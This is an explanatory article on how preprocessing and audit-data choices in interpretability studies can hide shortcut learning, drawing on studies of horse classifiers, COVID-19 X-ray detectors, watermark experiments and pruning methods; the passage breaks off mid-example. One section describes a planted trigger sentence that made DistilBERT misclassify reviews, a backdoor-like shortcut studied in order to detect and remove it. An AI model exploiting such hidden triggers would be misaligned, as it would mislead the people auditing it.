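# How preprocessing choices in interpretability studies hide the shortcuts they should expose

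## Shortcuts, explanations and the steps that come before them

Interpretability research studies how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. One practical use is catching models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. A cue is any property of an input that a model can use to reach its output. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is about, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, hiss in a recording or a stock phrase in a prompt. Preprocessing here means everything people do to choose or alter inputs before the model or the explanation method receives them. Researchers seldom explain a model on raw inputs. They choose which examples to study, crop or filter them and put them into a standard format, and any of these steps can remove the shortcut before the explanation method runs.

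Reliance on a shortcut is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's expression and posture. A 2024 survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, defines the effect formally. Only some features of an input are relevant to the task as its designers intend it. Any correlation between the other features and the target is spurious, even if it is perfect, and a model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world; for example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from data collection, such as when only the waterbird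 photographs carry a photographer's signature.

### The horse classifier

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics over small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network, pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on PASCAL images. Their average precision on the class "horse" was almost the same, at 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 per cent for the network.

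The researchers then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel has a portion. The portions add up to the score: R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x), where f(x) is the output for image x and each R is the relevance of one pixel. The network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

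Two edits confirmed the finding. When the tag was painted out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The classifier also labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow "horse" after the tag was pasted onto it.

The heatmaps could expose the tag because it was still in the images. An attribution method can only divide the score among things the input contains, so when the tag was edited out of the horse photograph, the strong relevance in the corner vanished and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. This change was observed directly on one fixed model. If an auditor had first cropped the lower edge off every photograph, they would have found no sign of the tag in the heatmaps, but the classifier would still have depended on it. The only trace would have been a drop in accuracy, because the classifier would no longer have recognized some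 of the horses.

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also built Spectral Relevance Analysis, which shrinks the heatmaps, clusters similar ones and presents the clusters to a person. For "horse" it produced four clusters: horse and rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles of show jumping. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Later users often cluster attributions from deeper layers instead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that cues occupying the same pixels, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are hard to tell apart in an ordinary heatmap.

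### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The horse classifier learned from labelled photographs. Many newer systems are built on a foundation model, a large general model that learns without task labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). A model of this kind turns each image into a vector and has no class score to explain. Classifiers built on it depend on which images have similar vectors, so the researchers used BiLRP, which explains the similarity itself. It divides the dot product of two images' vectors among pairs of patches, one from each image.

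The researchers first examined PubMedCLIP, a medical descendant of OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP. A classifier trained on its vectors to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The scans came from a large US National Institutes of Health archive with no COVID cases and a smaller, more varied GitHub collection that held all of them. The classifier got every archive scan in the test right, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2 per cent, and it raised a false alarm on 40 per cent of the COVID-negative ones. In the pairs of COVID-positive scans that the researchers show, BiLRP traced the similarity to lettering on both images, and they attribute the false alarms to this. They had resized every scan to 224 by 224 pixels and cropped it to the centre, which left enough lettering for the analysis to find, but a tighter crop around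 the lungs might well have removed it.

The pattern also appeared outside medicine. CLIP judged two garbage trucks similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted the logo into every truck picture, so that it no longer distinguished the classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent, while that of a network trained with labels fell only from 83.8 to 83.2. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, did not respond to the logo but did respond to people in photographs of fish. On a rebalanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, SimCLR dropped from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent and BarlowTwins from 83.1 to 75.6. Both models learn by matching differently cropped versions of the same image. The researchers suspect that this preprocessing step helped create the shortcut, because a person in the middle of the frame survives most crops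 and is enough to make the match.

A flaw of this kind can pass from one model to others built on it. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, reports in its summary *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP's reliance on text comes from CLIP. Any other model built on CLIP may inherit it.

### Four kinds of explanation and the inputs they need

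An attribution is a score for how much one part of an input contributed to a model's output, and an attribution map lays these scores over the pixels or words. Each map describes the model's behavior on a single input, and it is not always reliable even for that input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

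A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property, such as which hospital a scan came from, using a model's activations. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes an input. In the simplest case, the probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activations, W and b are what the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. Training requires many inputs labeled for that property, so a probe will not find a shortcut that nobody thought to label. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it.

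A circuit is a subset of the model's internal connections said to carry out a task. To find one, researchers typically run the model on an input, replace one component's activations with those from a run on an altered input, and measure how much the output changes. They need a set of inputs that exercise the task, usually each paired with an altered version, and they count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that set. Barez and colleagues estimate that in practice a circuit explains about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. More recent methods trace a circuit for one prompt at a time, including complex user queries, where the computation can vary a lot from one input to the next.

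Sparse autoencoder features come from a second network, trained to rebuild the model's activations, h, from only a few active parts. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, z lists how strongly each part is active, and λ sets how heavily that activity is penalised. Each feature is the direction in the activations that corresponds to one of these parts. Training requires activations from a large corpus. Naming a feature then involves a further choice of examples, because researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share.

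So all these methods depend on someone's choice of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a mechanistic explanation as relative to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples.

### From raw input to explanation

For example, someone might select a chest X-ray for a study because it is a clear frontal view, then crop or filter it. Software then formats the image by resizing it to the dimensions the model accepts and rescaling the pixel values. For a language model, formatting may mean placing a few words into a prompt template, a fixed sentence frame in which only those words vary. After the model runs, the explanation method also discards information. Spectral Relevance Analysis shrinks its heatmaps before clustering them, and BiLRP merges pixels into patches and omits links close to zero.

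Audit inputs are the prepared inputs on which researchers explain or test the model. Deployed inputs are those the model receives in use. A shortcut stays hidden when it is in the deployed inputs but not in the audit inputs, so it matters a great deal where else a preparation step applies.

An audit-only step is preprocessing applied during the audit but not when the model is in use. Trimming the tags off the horse photographs before computing heatmaps would be an example, if the classifier still received untrimmed photographs in deployment. This is the most direct way to hide a shortcut, because it removes the cue from the audit but leaves it in the inputs the model receives in use.

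Shared steps are those applied in training, audit and use. One such step created the shortcut that clustering revealed in the neural network of Lapuschkin and colleagues. The network accepted only square images, so the software scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network came to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the square in other ways changed the network's output strongly. The audit could find the cue because the audit images had the same filling. A shared step that removes a cue hides nothing about the model in use, because that model never receives the cue either.

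A dropped step is one that developers apply in training and audit but omit or change in use. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated this with a detector of manufacturing defects that scores a product photograph by its distance from the nearest defect-free examples. They had shrunk the photographs with a fast method that leaves fine pixel-level noise in place. Pixel heatmaps fell mostly on the real defects and partly on the background. The researchers saw that the background part came from the fine noise only when they split the score by spatial frequency. They then switched to a smoother resizing method, as an engineer might after deployment. This improved the image quality, but the detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Cropping can cause the reverse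 problem. If developers crop out a cue in training and audit but skip the crop in use, the model receives material on which nobody has trained or examined it.

### Why a retrained model cannot stand in for the original

Training a new model on cropped images and explaining that model does not resolve worries about cropping, because even a sound explanation of it is not evidence about the model trained on full images. A horse classifier that has never received the lower edge of a photograph cannot have learned to use the tag there, so its clean heatmaps don't show whether the original classifier uses it. The experiment measures how well a model can do the task without the cropped region, which is a fact about the data.

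Two models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different cues, as the two horse classifiers did. Changes smaller than full retraining can also affect explanations. *How to Probe* (2025) reports that attributions depend heavily on how developers trained a network's final classification layer, which holds under a tenth of its parameters. Barez and colleagues caution that an explanation validated at one checkpoint, a saved stage of a training run, may not apply to another checkpoint of the same model.

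### Reasons for preprocessing

Privacy is often the reason for preprocessing that leaves researchers the least choice. Hospitals have to remove names, dates and hospital codes from scans and clinical notes before releasing them for research. But models can use these details as shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists hospital identifiers among the cues that medical models have relied on. An anonymised audit set can therefore lack cues that are still present in the scans used on the ward.

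Short inputs and a narrow task also reduce computation, which makes them a sensible choice for methods that need a lot of it. One automatic method of finding circuits needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. A faster one approximates the effects of all the connections from two forward passes and one backward pass.

Researchers who want to isolate one mechanism also have a technical reason to simplify. If they swap activations between two inputs that differ in ten respects, they can't tell which difference mattered, so it helps to use inputs that differ in only one. Averaging over many similar inputs then reduces the noise from individual examples.

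The last common reason is to remove confounds. A probe for parts of speech may succeed by tracking how common a word is, so a careful researcher balances word frequency across the classes. This is appropriate when studying what a model encodes. But in an audit of what a deployed model relies on, the confound may be what the audit needs to find, and it can then be worth removing permanently. Kauffmann and colleagues did this by adding a blur layer at the input of their defect detector, which raised the F1 score under the new resizing method to 0.93. Because the blur is part of the detector, it is applied whenever the detector runs.

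## Why an explanation misses a cue that its inputs lack

A model with two parts is enough to show how clean audit inputs can hide a shortcut. Let h be the output of a horse detector and t the output of a tag detector. Each is 1 if the photograph contains the thing in question and 0 if it does not. The model computes the score

s = 2h + 3t

and labels the photograph "horse" if s is above 1.5. A horse scores 2 without a tag and 5 with one, and a cat without a tag scores 0, so the model gets all of these right. But a cat with a tag scores 3, and the model labels it a horse.

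Suppose an auditor has only photographs without tags, so t = 0 in every audit image, and the model makes no errors on them. The auditor explains its scores with gradient × input, an attribution method that multiplies each quantity by the rate at which the score changes with it. The horse detector gets h × ∂s/∂h = 2h, and the tag detector gets t × ∂s/∂t = 3t. For a horse photograph without a tag, these equal 2 and 0. Both values are correct for that photograph, because the tag detector added nothing to its score, but they don't show that the model ignores tags in general. On these images, s = 2h + 3t produces the same scores and attributions as s = 2h would, so collecting more photographs without tags wouldn't reveal that the model uses them.

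Other attribution methods have the same limitation. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, show that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, all build their scores from terms of the form

Rᵢⱼ = aᵢ · ρ(wᵢⱼ) · dⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit j in the next layer, ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0, and dⱼ reflects how the rest of the network uses unit j. If aᵢ is 0, the term is 0, however large the weight. Searching for a circuit by swapping activations doesn't help either, because a swap between two clean photographs replaces one zero with another.

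### Gradients and silent units

A plain gradient is not multiplied by the input. In the worked model, ∂s/∂t is 3 for every photograph, tagged or not, so an auditor who looked at it would see that the score is more sensitive to the tag detector than to the horse detector.

This works only because the auditor in the example can inspect t directly. In a real network, the tag detector would be a hidden unit that computes its output from pixels, and many such units output exactly 0 until their input passes a threshold. Let p measure how closely the corner of the photograph resembles a tag, and let t = max(0, p − 1). A corner with a tag has p = 2, so t = 1. A corner with grass might have p = 0.2, so t = 0. The gradient of the score with respect to p is 3 when p is above 1 and 0 when p is below 1. Slightly changing the grass pixels does not switch the detector on, so a gradient map over the pixels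 is blank in that corner.

Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the actual one, also misses the cue, because p only rises from 0 to 0.2 along that path and never reaches the threshold. The weight of 3 is still in the network, and an auditor could in principle inspect it. But a large network has thousands of hidden units, and this one is inactive on every photograph the auditor has, so the auditor has no evidence of what it detects.

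### A user who holds only clean data

Linhardt and colleagues consider a user in this position. A third party trains a classifier on photographs, and many of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag. The user gets the model without its training data and checks it on a small collection of their own images, which happens to contain no tags. The predictions are right and the heatmaps highlight the animals, so the user deploys the model, and it then labels tagged cats as horses. The choice of audit images removed the cue without any cropping, which can easily happen when people build on large pretrained models whose training data they cannot inspect.

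Each of the main image experiments used three datasets. The training data contained the cue. The available data, which represented the data a user has, included up to 700 images per class, all without the cue. The test data came in two versions, one without the cue and one with the cue added to every image in every class, so that it no longer predicted the label. The researchers could then attribute any difference in accuracy between the two versions to the cue.

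The cues were a three-pixel mark on 70 per cent of the handwritten eights in the MNIST digit collection, coloured patches in 1.5 per cent of the images of one type of skin lesion, a watermark and web address on 44 per cent of ImageNet's "carton" photographs, and a grey frame around 3 per cent of its mountain bike photographs. Of these, the researchers added only the mark on the digits. For the ImageNet tests, they used standard, publicly available pretrained networks, which had already learned the shortcuts.

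Accuracy fell on every task when the cue was in all the images. The digit classifier lost about 30 per cent of its clean accuracy. This is direct evidence about fixed models, because the same network received both versions of the test set. The evidence about explanations is less direct, because nobody inspected them. The researchers instead assumed that a user would approve the explanation of every clean image the model classified correctly.

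Fine-tuning the model on the clean data before using it is an obvious precaution, but on the skin lesions it improved accuracy on clean images and left accuracy on images with patches virtually unchanged. The worked model shows why, since the slope of the training loss with respect to the tag weight has t as a factor. On clean photographs t is 0, so the slope is also 0 and training leaves the weight at 3.

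### Pruning what nobody has inspected

The researchers' own remedy, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization, weakens every part of the model that the clean data did not exercise. It looks for new weights that keep the explanations of the available images close to what they were, while making the model respond as little as possible to anything else. For a single weight, and taking ρ(w) = w, it minimises

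E[(a·w·d − a·w₀·d)² + λ(w·d)²]

where w₀ is the old weight, w is the new one and E is the average over the available images. The first term penalises changes to the attribution. The second penalises the response the model would have if the unit became active. It does not contain a, so it counts even for a unit that is silent on all the available images. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

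E[a²d²](w − w₀) + λE[d²]w = 0

and therefore

w = w₀ · E[a²d²] / (E[a²d²] + λE[d²])

If a and d are independent, E[a²d²] equals E[a²]E[d²], and E[d²] cancels. Every weight leading out of the unit is then multiplied by

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

In the worked model, E[h²] = 1 and E[t²] = 0 over the clean horse photographs, and λ = 0.1. The horse detector keeps 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, of its weight, and the tag detector keeps 0/0.1, or none. The new score is 1.82h. A horse still passes the threshold of 1.5 and a cat with a tag now scores 0, so the user has removed the shortcut without finding out that it existed.

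λ is difficult to choose. If it is above one third, even an ordinary horse would score less than 1.5. The user has no images with the cue and so cannot measure the benefit of pruning. Linhardt and colleagues therefore choose the strongest pruning that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-back clean images within 5 per cent. Real networks often spread a cue over units that are also useful for the task, so their second version of the method works on combinations of units rather than single units. It largely keeps the directions in which a layer's activations vary most across the clean images, and weakens those in which they hardly vary.

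On the digits, both versions stayed within about 4 per cent of the original clean accuracy and had almost no gap between marked and unmarked images. The second version was the only method tested that raised accuracy on skin lesions with patches by more than 10 percentage points. It was also the most robust method overall on the carton photographs, though fine-tuning did better at telling cartons from envelopes. No method improved on the original network on the framed bicycle images, where the frame had only a small effect and pruning did about as much harm as good.

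The clearest results come from film reviews. The researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive reviews on which they trained DistilBERT, a small language model. The trained model classified 92.4 per cent of ordinary test reviews correctly, but only 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when every review ended with the sentence. After the researchers pruned the model using 2,000 clean reviews, it classified 90.1 per cent of ordinary reviews and 88.8 per cent of reviews with the added sentence correctly. The model had mainly picked up the fragment "fine" inside "unrefined", and when the researchers left "unrefined" out of the sentence, the shortcut did not form. An auditor who read only explanations of ordinary reviews would have had little reason to test for this shortcut.

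Pruning also removes features the model needs. Suppose the worked model had a third detector, r, with a weight of 2, for horses seen from behind, and that r is 1 in one audit image out of a hundred. Then E[r²] = 0.01, c is 0.01/0.11, and the weight falls from 2 to 0.18. The model would no longer recognise a horse that only this detector picks up. The formula cannot distinguish a rare but legitimate feature from a shortcut, because it depends only on how active each unit was. When Linhardt and colleagues pruned with as few as 25 images per class, accuracy on clean test images tended to fall, because so small a sample did not activate all the features the model needed.

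The researchers found a related drawback of pruning in a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. For its clean data, they picked 200 correctly classified images per class with at least 75 per cent of the relevance in the hair region, so the explanations looked right by design. When they compared the original and pruned models on new photographs, they found that the original had treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair. Pruning weakened this effect, and the classifier detected more of the blond men and of the blond people wearing neckties. But it detected fewer blond people in hats or in blurry photographs. The researchers think the original model had relied on loosely related features, such as makeup, when the hair was hard to see.

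They suggest comparing the original and pruned models' outputs in use. In the worked example, a tagged cat would score 3 on one model and 0 on the other, which would make the photograph worth examining. However, some disagreements would occur because the pruning had removed legitimate features.

### When the auditor does not know what to look for

An auditor can miss a cue even when the images contain it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested several explanation methods on models in which they had planted shortcuts. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. In the training images for some models, a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one class.

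To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the marked class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue. The model in the worked example would score 100 per cent on cats, since it classifies every clean cat image as a horse once a tag is added.

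Adebayo and colleagues then compared attribution maps using a visual similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On images without the tag, the maps of the spurious and normal models scored 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for the fourth, guided backpropagation. They conclude that these maps would not alert anyone to an unknown tag. The scores alone are weak support for this, because by their own rule of thumb, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, and an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison.

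The results on images with the tag are more troubling. The table gives the similarity between each model's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A reliable method would produce high similarity for the spurious model and low similarity for the normal one.

| Task | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
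| Bone age | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Spurious | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the scores are almost the same whether or not the model used the tag, and for the plain gradient the normal model's score is higher. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model used it. All four methods were also poor at indicating reliance on the blurred background, even when the blur was in the image.

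The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. When they supplied only ordinary concepts for the task, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so TCAV can help confirm a shortcut only if someone already suspects it.

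Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. People who saw only the spurious model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Explanations lowered the median to 3, the midpoint of the scale, among participants who had not been warned about possible cues. Among those who knew what to look for, only TCAV lowered it to 2. With SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, these informed participants gave the spurious model a median of 3, one point below their rating of the normal model.

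Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on inputs that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue favours. The class matters because, if the worked model also had a separate "cat" score that did not depend on t, explaining that score for a tagged cat would assign zero attribution to the tag.

### Maps that follow bright edges

The false alarms raise the question of what attribution maps respond to. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied this using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained one group of networks with the watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, a second group with it on half of each species, and a third without it.

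The networks trained on unevenly distributed watermarks did learn a shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture, was 92 per cent when the watermarks in the test images were distributed as unevenly as in training, but 79 per cent when they were equally common on both animals. For the networks trained on evenly distributed watermarks, it stayed between 88 and 90 per cent on every test set.

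The researchers then explained each test image twice, with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods, including a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means that the watermark area had average importance. Without the watermark, the values were mostly close to 1. With it, Integrated Gradients averaged 1.89 on cat pictures for the networks that had learned the shortcut, 1.72 for those trained on evenly distributed watermarks, and 2.44 for those trained without watermarks.

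Across the five methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or irrelevant in training explained 2 to 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, also highlighted the watermark.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures carried the same information, and networks trained on them performed about as well as before. But for two of the five methods, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. A third method, Integrated Gradients, showed the same reversal in the two groups of networks trained with watermarks. Methods that multiply by the input would be expected to behave this way, since a bright pixel has a value near 1 under one coding and near 0 under the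 other.

Some of the importance the maps gave the watermark may be accurate. Networks trained without watermarks ranked animals less well when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks did affect their output. A network trained on evenly distributed watermarks might use the watermark to work out what lies underneath it, which is not a shortcut. The study covered only one standard type of network and used default settings for the explanation methods. Still, the maps barely distinguished a network that had learned the shortcut from one that had not, and an audit depends on that distinction.

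Clark and colleagues say their results challenge the reading of the horse heatmaps, in which the bright tag stood out. The conclusion about the horse classifier still holds, because edits that removed or added the tag also support it. In the worked model, the corresponding test is to add a tag to a clean cat, which raises the score from 0 to 3.

### When only a few examples separate the cue from the label

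Images with the cue are also of limited use if almost all of them belong to the same class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five ways of correcting a model under this condition. Most of its datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the groups that broke the link between cue and label had only 8 training and 2 validation images each. In the slides of breast-cancer tissue, the cue was the colour cast of the hospital's images. When the link between cue and label was strongest, the uncorrected network reached 99 per cent accuracy on the validation images but 55.3 per cent on a balanced test set.

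Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, but in these datasets only 32 images were available for this. In most cases the network had memorised the exceptions and already classified all 32 correctly, which left few errors for retraining to correct. On synthetic pictures of squares, where background brightness was the cue, the method raised accuracy only from 51.1 to 52.1 per cent. On a set of ovarian follicle images with 93 examples per group, it raised average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5 to 82.7 per cent.

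Most of the methods also need someone to label which images contain the cue. The researchers tried to get these labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis, the technique that had clustered the horse heatmaps, and got usable ones for five of the nine dataset versions. In face photographs where the cue was a watermark's strength, only 20 per cent of the images the technique placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. On some tissue slides, it picked out a black bar covering part of the image, rather than the colour cast. Good clusters sometimes took so much tuning that the researchers doubt someone who did not already know the cue could have found them.

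Choosing between corrected models was also unreliable, because accuracy for a group with two validation images can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. On the squares, one method scored 86.8 per cent with labels from the clustering and 79.6 per cent with the true labels, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical.

The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, came first on six of the nine versions and reached 94.5 per cent on the squares. It uses a generative model to edit an image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then determines whether the true class has also changed. If it has not, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The comparison favoured this method somewhat, because the teacher was a network trained on balanced data rather than a human expert.

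The method could expose a cue missing from the original photograph in the worked example by adding a tag to a clean photograph of a cat. But the study's generative model was trained on images that contained the cue. A user with only clean photographs could not train it to add tags.

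## Cropping, masking and re-encoding images

Much of the evidence on image preprocessing comes from medicine, where doctors can usually say which part of a picture should matter. To diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray, a radiologist examines the lungs, but the image also shows shoulders, wires, lettering and a dark margin. Researchers often remove this surrounding material so that a model has to use the lungs. Cropping keeps a rectangle and discards the rest. Masking keeps the image's dimensions but blanks everything outside an outline, usually in black. Re-encoding keeps the whole scene but changes the pixels, for example by resizing the image, reducing its number of grey levels or saving it in another file format.

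### COVID-19 detectors and the edges of the X-ray

In the first months of the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive scans from one source and their negative scans from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on similar data to find out what they would learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). One of their two datasets combined 112,120 negative scans from a US National Institutes of Health archive with 408 positive scans from a GitHub collection of images taken from scientific publications and websites. Networks trained on this dataset lost about half of their predictive performance on scans from Spain.

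The researchers computed attribution maps with Expected Gradients, which works like Integrated Gradients but starts from many real scans instead of one blank image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the image edges and laterality markers (letters that show the patient's left or right side).

To check the maps, the researchers exchanged the markers of a positive and a negative scan. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative scan and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. In each scan, at most four of 1,000 random patch swaps had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative scan up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive scans, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

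These edits are direct evidence that fixed networks used the cues. The researchers did not test what cropping would have hidden, but the markers and shoulders lie outside the lungs. If they had cropped the scans to the lungs for the audit alone, the maps could not have highlighted either cue.

Testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, in scans from hospitals outside their training data. A COVID-19 detector could therefore use these cues at both the training hospitals and the new one without losing accuracy. Beam direction can indicate severe illness because radiographers usually send the beam from front to back when a patient is too ill to take the standard position.

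### Cropping to the lungs

A crop around the lungs removes the corners and most of the lettering, but keeps any wires, tubes and bones that overlap the chest. It can also add a cue. Segmentation software usually outlines the lungs to place the crop, and if the software outlines diseased lungs less accurately, the size and position of the crop will differ between sick and healthy patients.

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) tested whether cropping improves a detector. They trained ten published designs on 20,515 examinations (8,337 positive) from 25 UK hospitals. They tested them on 11,204 scans from Leeds, whose hospitals they had kept out of the training data, and 852 from Granada in Spain. They then retrained the three best designs on images cropped to the smallest rectangle that contained both lungs, which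 kept the heart in view.

XceptionNet, a standard image network, performed best on the full Leeds scans. Its attribution maps highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. The more detailed of the two mapping methods also highlighted annotations, heart-monitor wires and breathing tubes.

The models retrained on crops did marginally worse in Leeds, where XceptionNet's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the full-image version. Harkness and colleagues had inspected the crops and found the lungs intact, so they suggest that the cropped models did worse because they had lost shortcuts such as annotations. They inferred this from separately trained models and did not test the original XceptionNet on a scan with its annotations erased. The original model's score also varied by about 0.01 between training runs, which is about the size of the drop. The crops may also have removed legitimate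 context.

On the Granada scans, two of the three cropped models did slightly better than their full-image versions. That would make sense if the full-image models had learned shortcuts specific to UK hospitals. But the Granada images came already cropped, which may have favoured models trained on crops, whatever cues those models used.

Cropping did not remove the effect of beam direction on how the heart appears. The beam ran from front to back in 83 per cent of the positive training scans and 65 per cent of the negative ones. The cropped XceptionNet produced more false positives on front-to-back scans than the full-image version, and its maps still highlighted medical devices inside the crop. The study is inconsistent about whether cropping helped to separate COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. Harkness and colleagues first say it may have helped, because counting every pneumonia as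 positive lowered the cropped model's AUROC more than the full-image model's. Later they report an error rate of 0.51 for the cropped model and 0.40 for the full-image one, and conclude that cropping made the separation worse.

### The outline a mask leaves behind

Masking removes more than cropping, since it can blank the heart and everything else between and around the lungs. Whatever lies inside the outline stays, including the scan's overall contrast and sharpness. The outline itself becomes a new feature of the image. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and mᵢ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, the model receives

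x′ᵢ = mᵢ · xᵢ

Lung tissue is rarely completely black, so the masked image reveals the mask as well as the original pixels inside it. A model can use the mask's area, width or roughness, which all depend partly on the software that drew it.

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, trained three standard networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They used 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, training once on full images and once on images with everything but the lungs blanked. The best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 with full images to 0.83 with masked ones, while the best score for other pneumonia fell from 0.91 to 0.89.

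The researchers combined the attribution maps of all the test images instead of picking a few examples. The full-image networks often relied on the upper corners, where the lettering usually is. The maps of the masked networks showed the shape of the lungs, and the researchers considered these networks more reliable despite their lower scores.

Another of their experiments weakens that conclusion. They trained networks to recognise which collection a scan came from, and the F1 score was 0.93 with full images and 0.78 with masked ones. For the archive that supplied most of the normal scans, it was 0.91 even after masking. So the visible lungs still contained a strong cue to the source, and therefore to the label. This does not prove that the COVID-19 networks used the cue, but if they did, their heatmaps would still have fallen on the lungs.

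A very simple model shows why such a heatmap proves so little. Suppose every lung pixel is 1, every other pixel is 0, and the model adds them all up:
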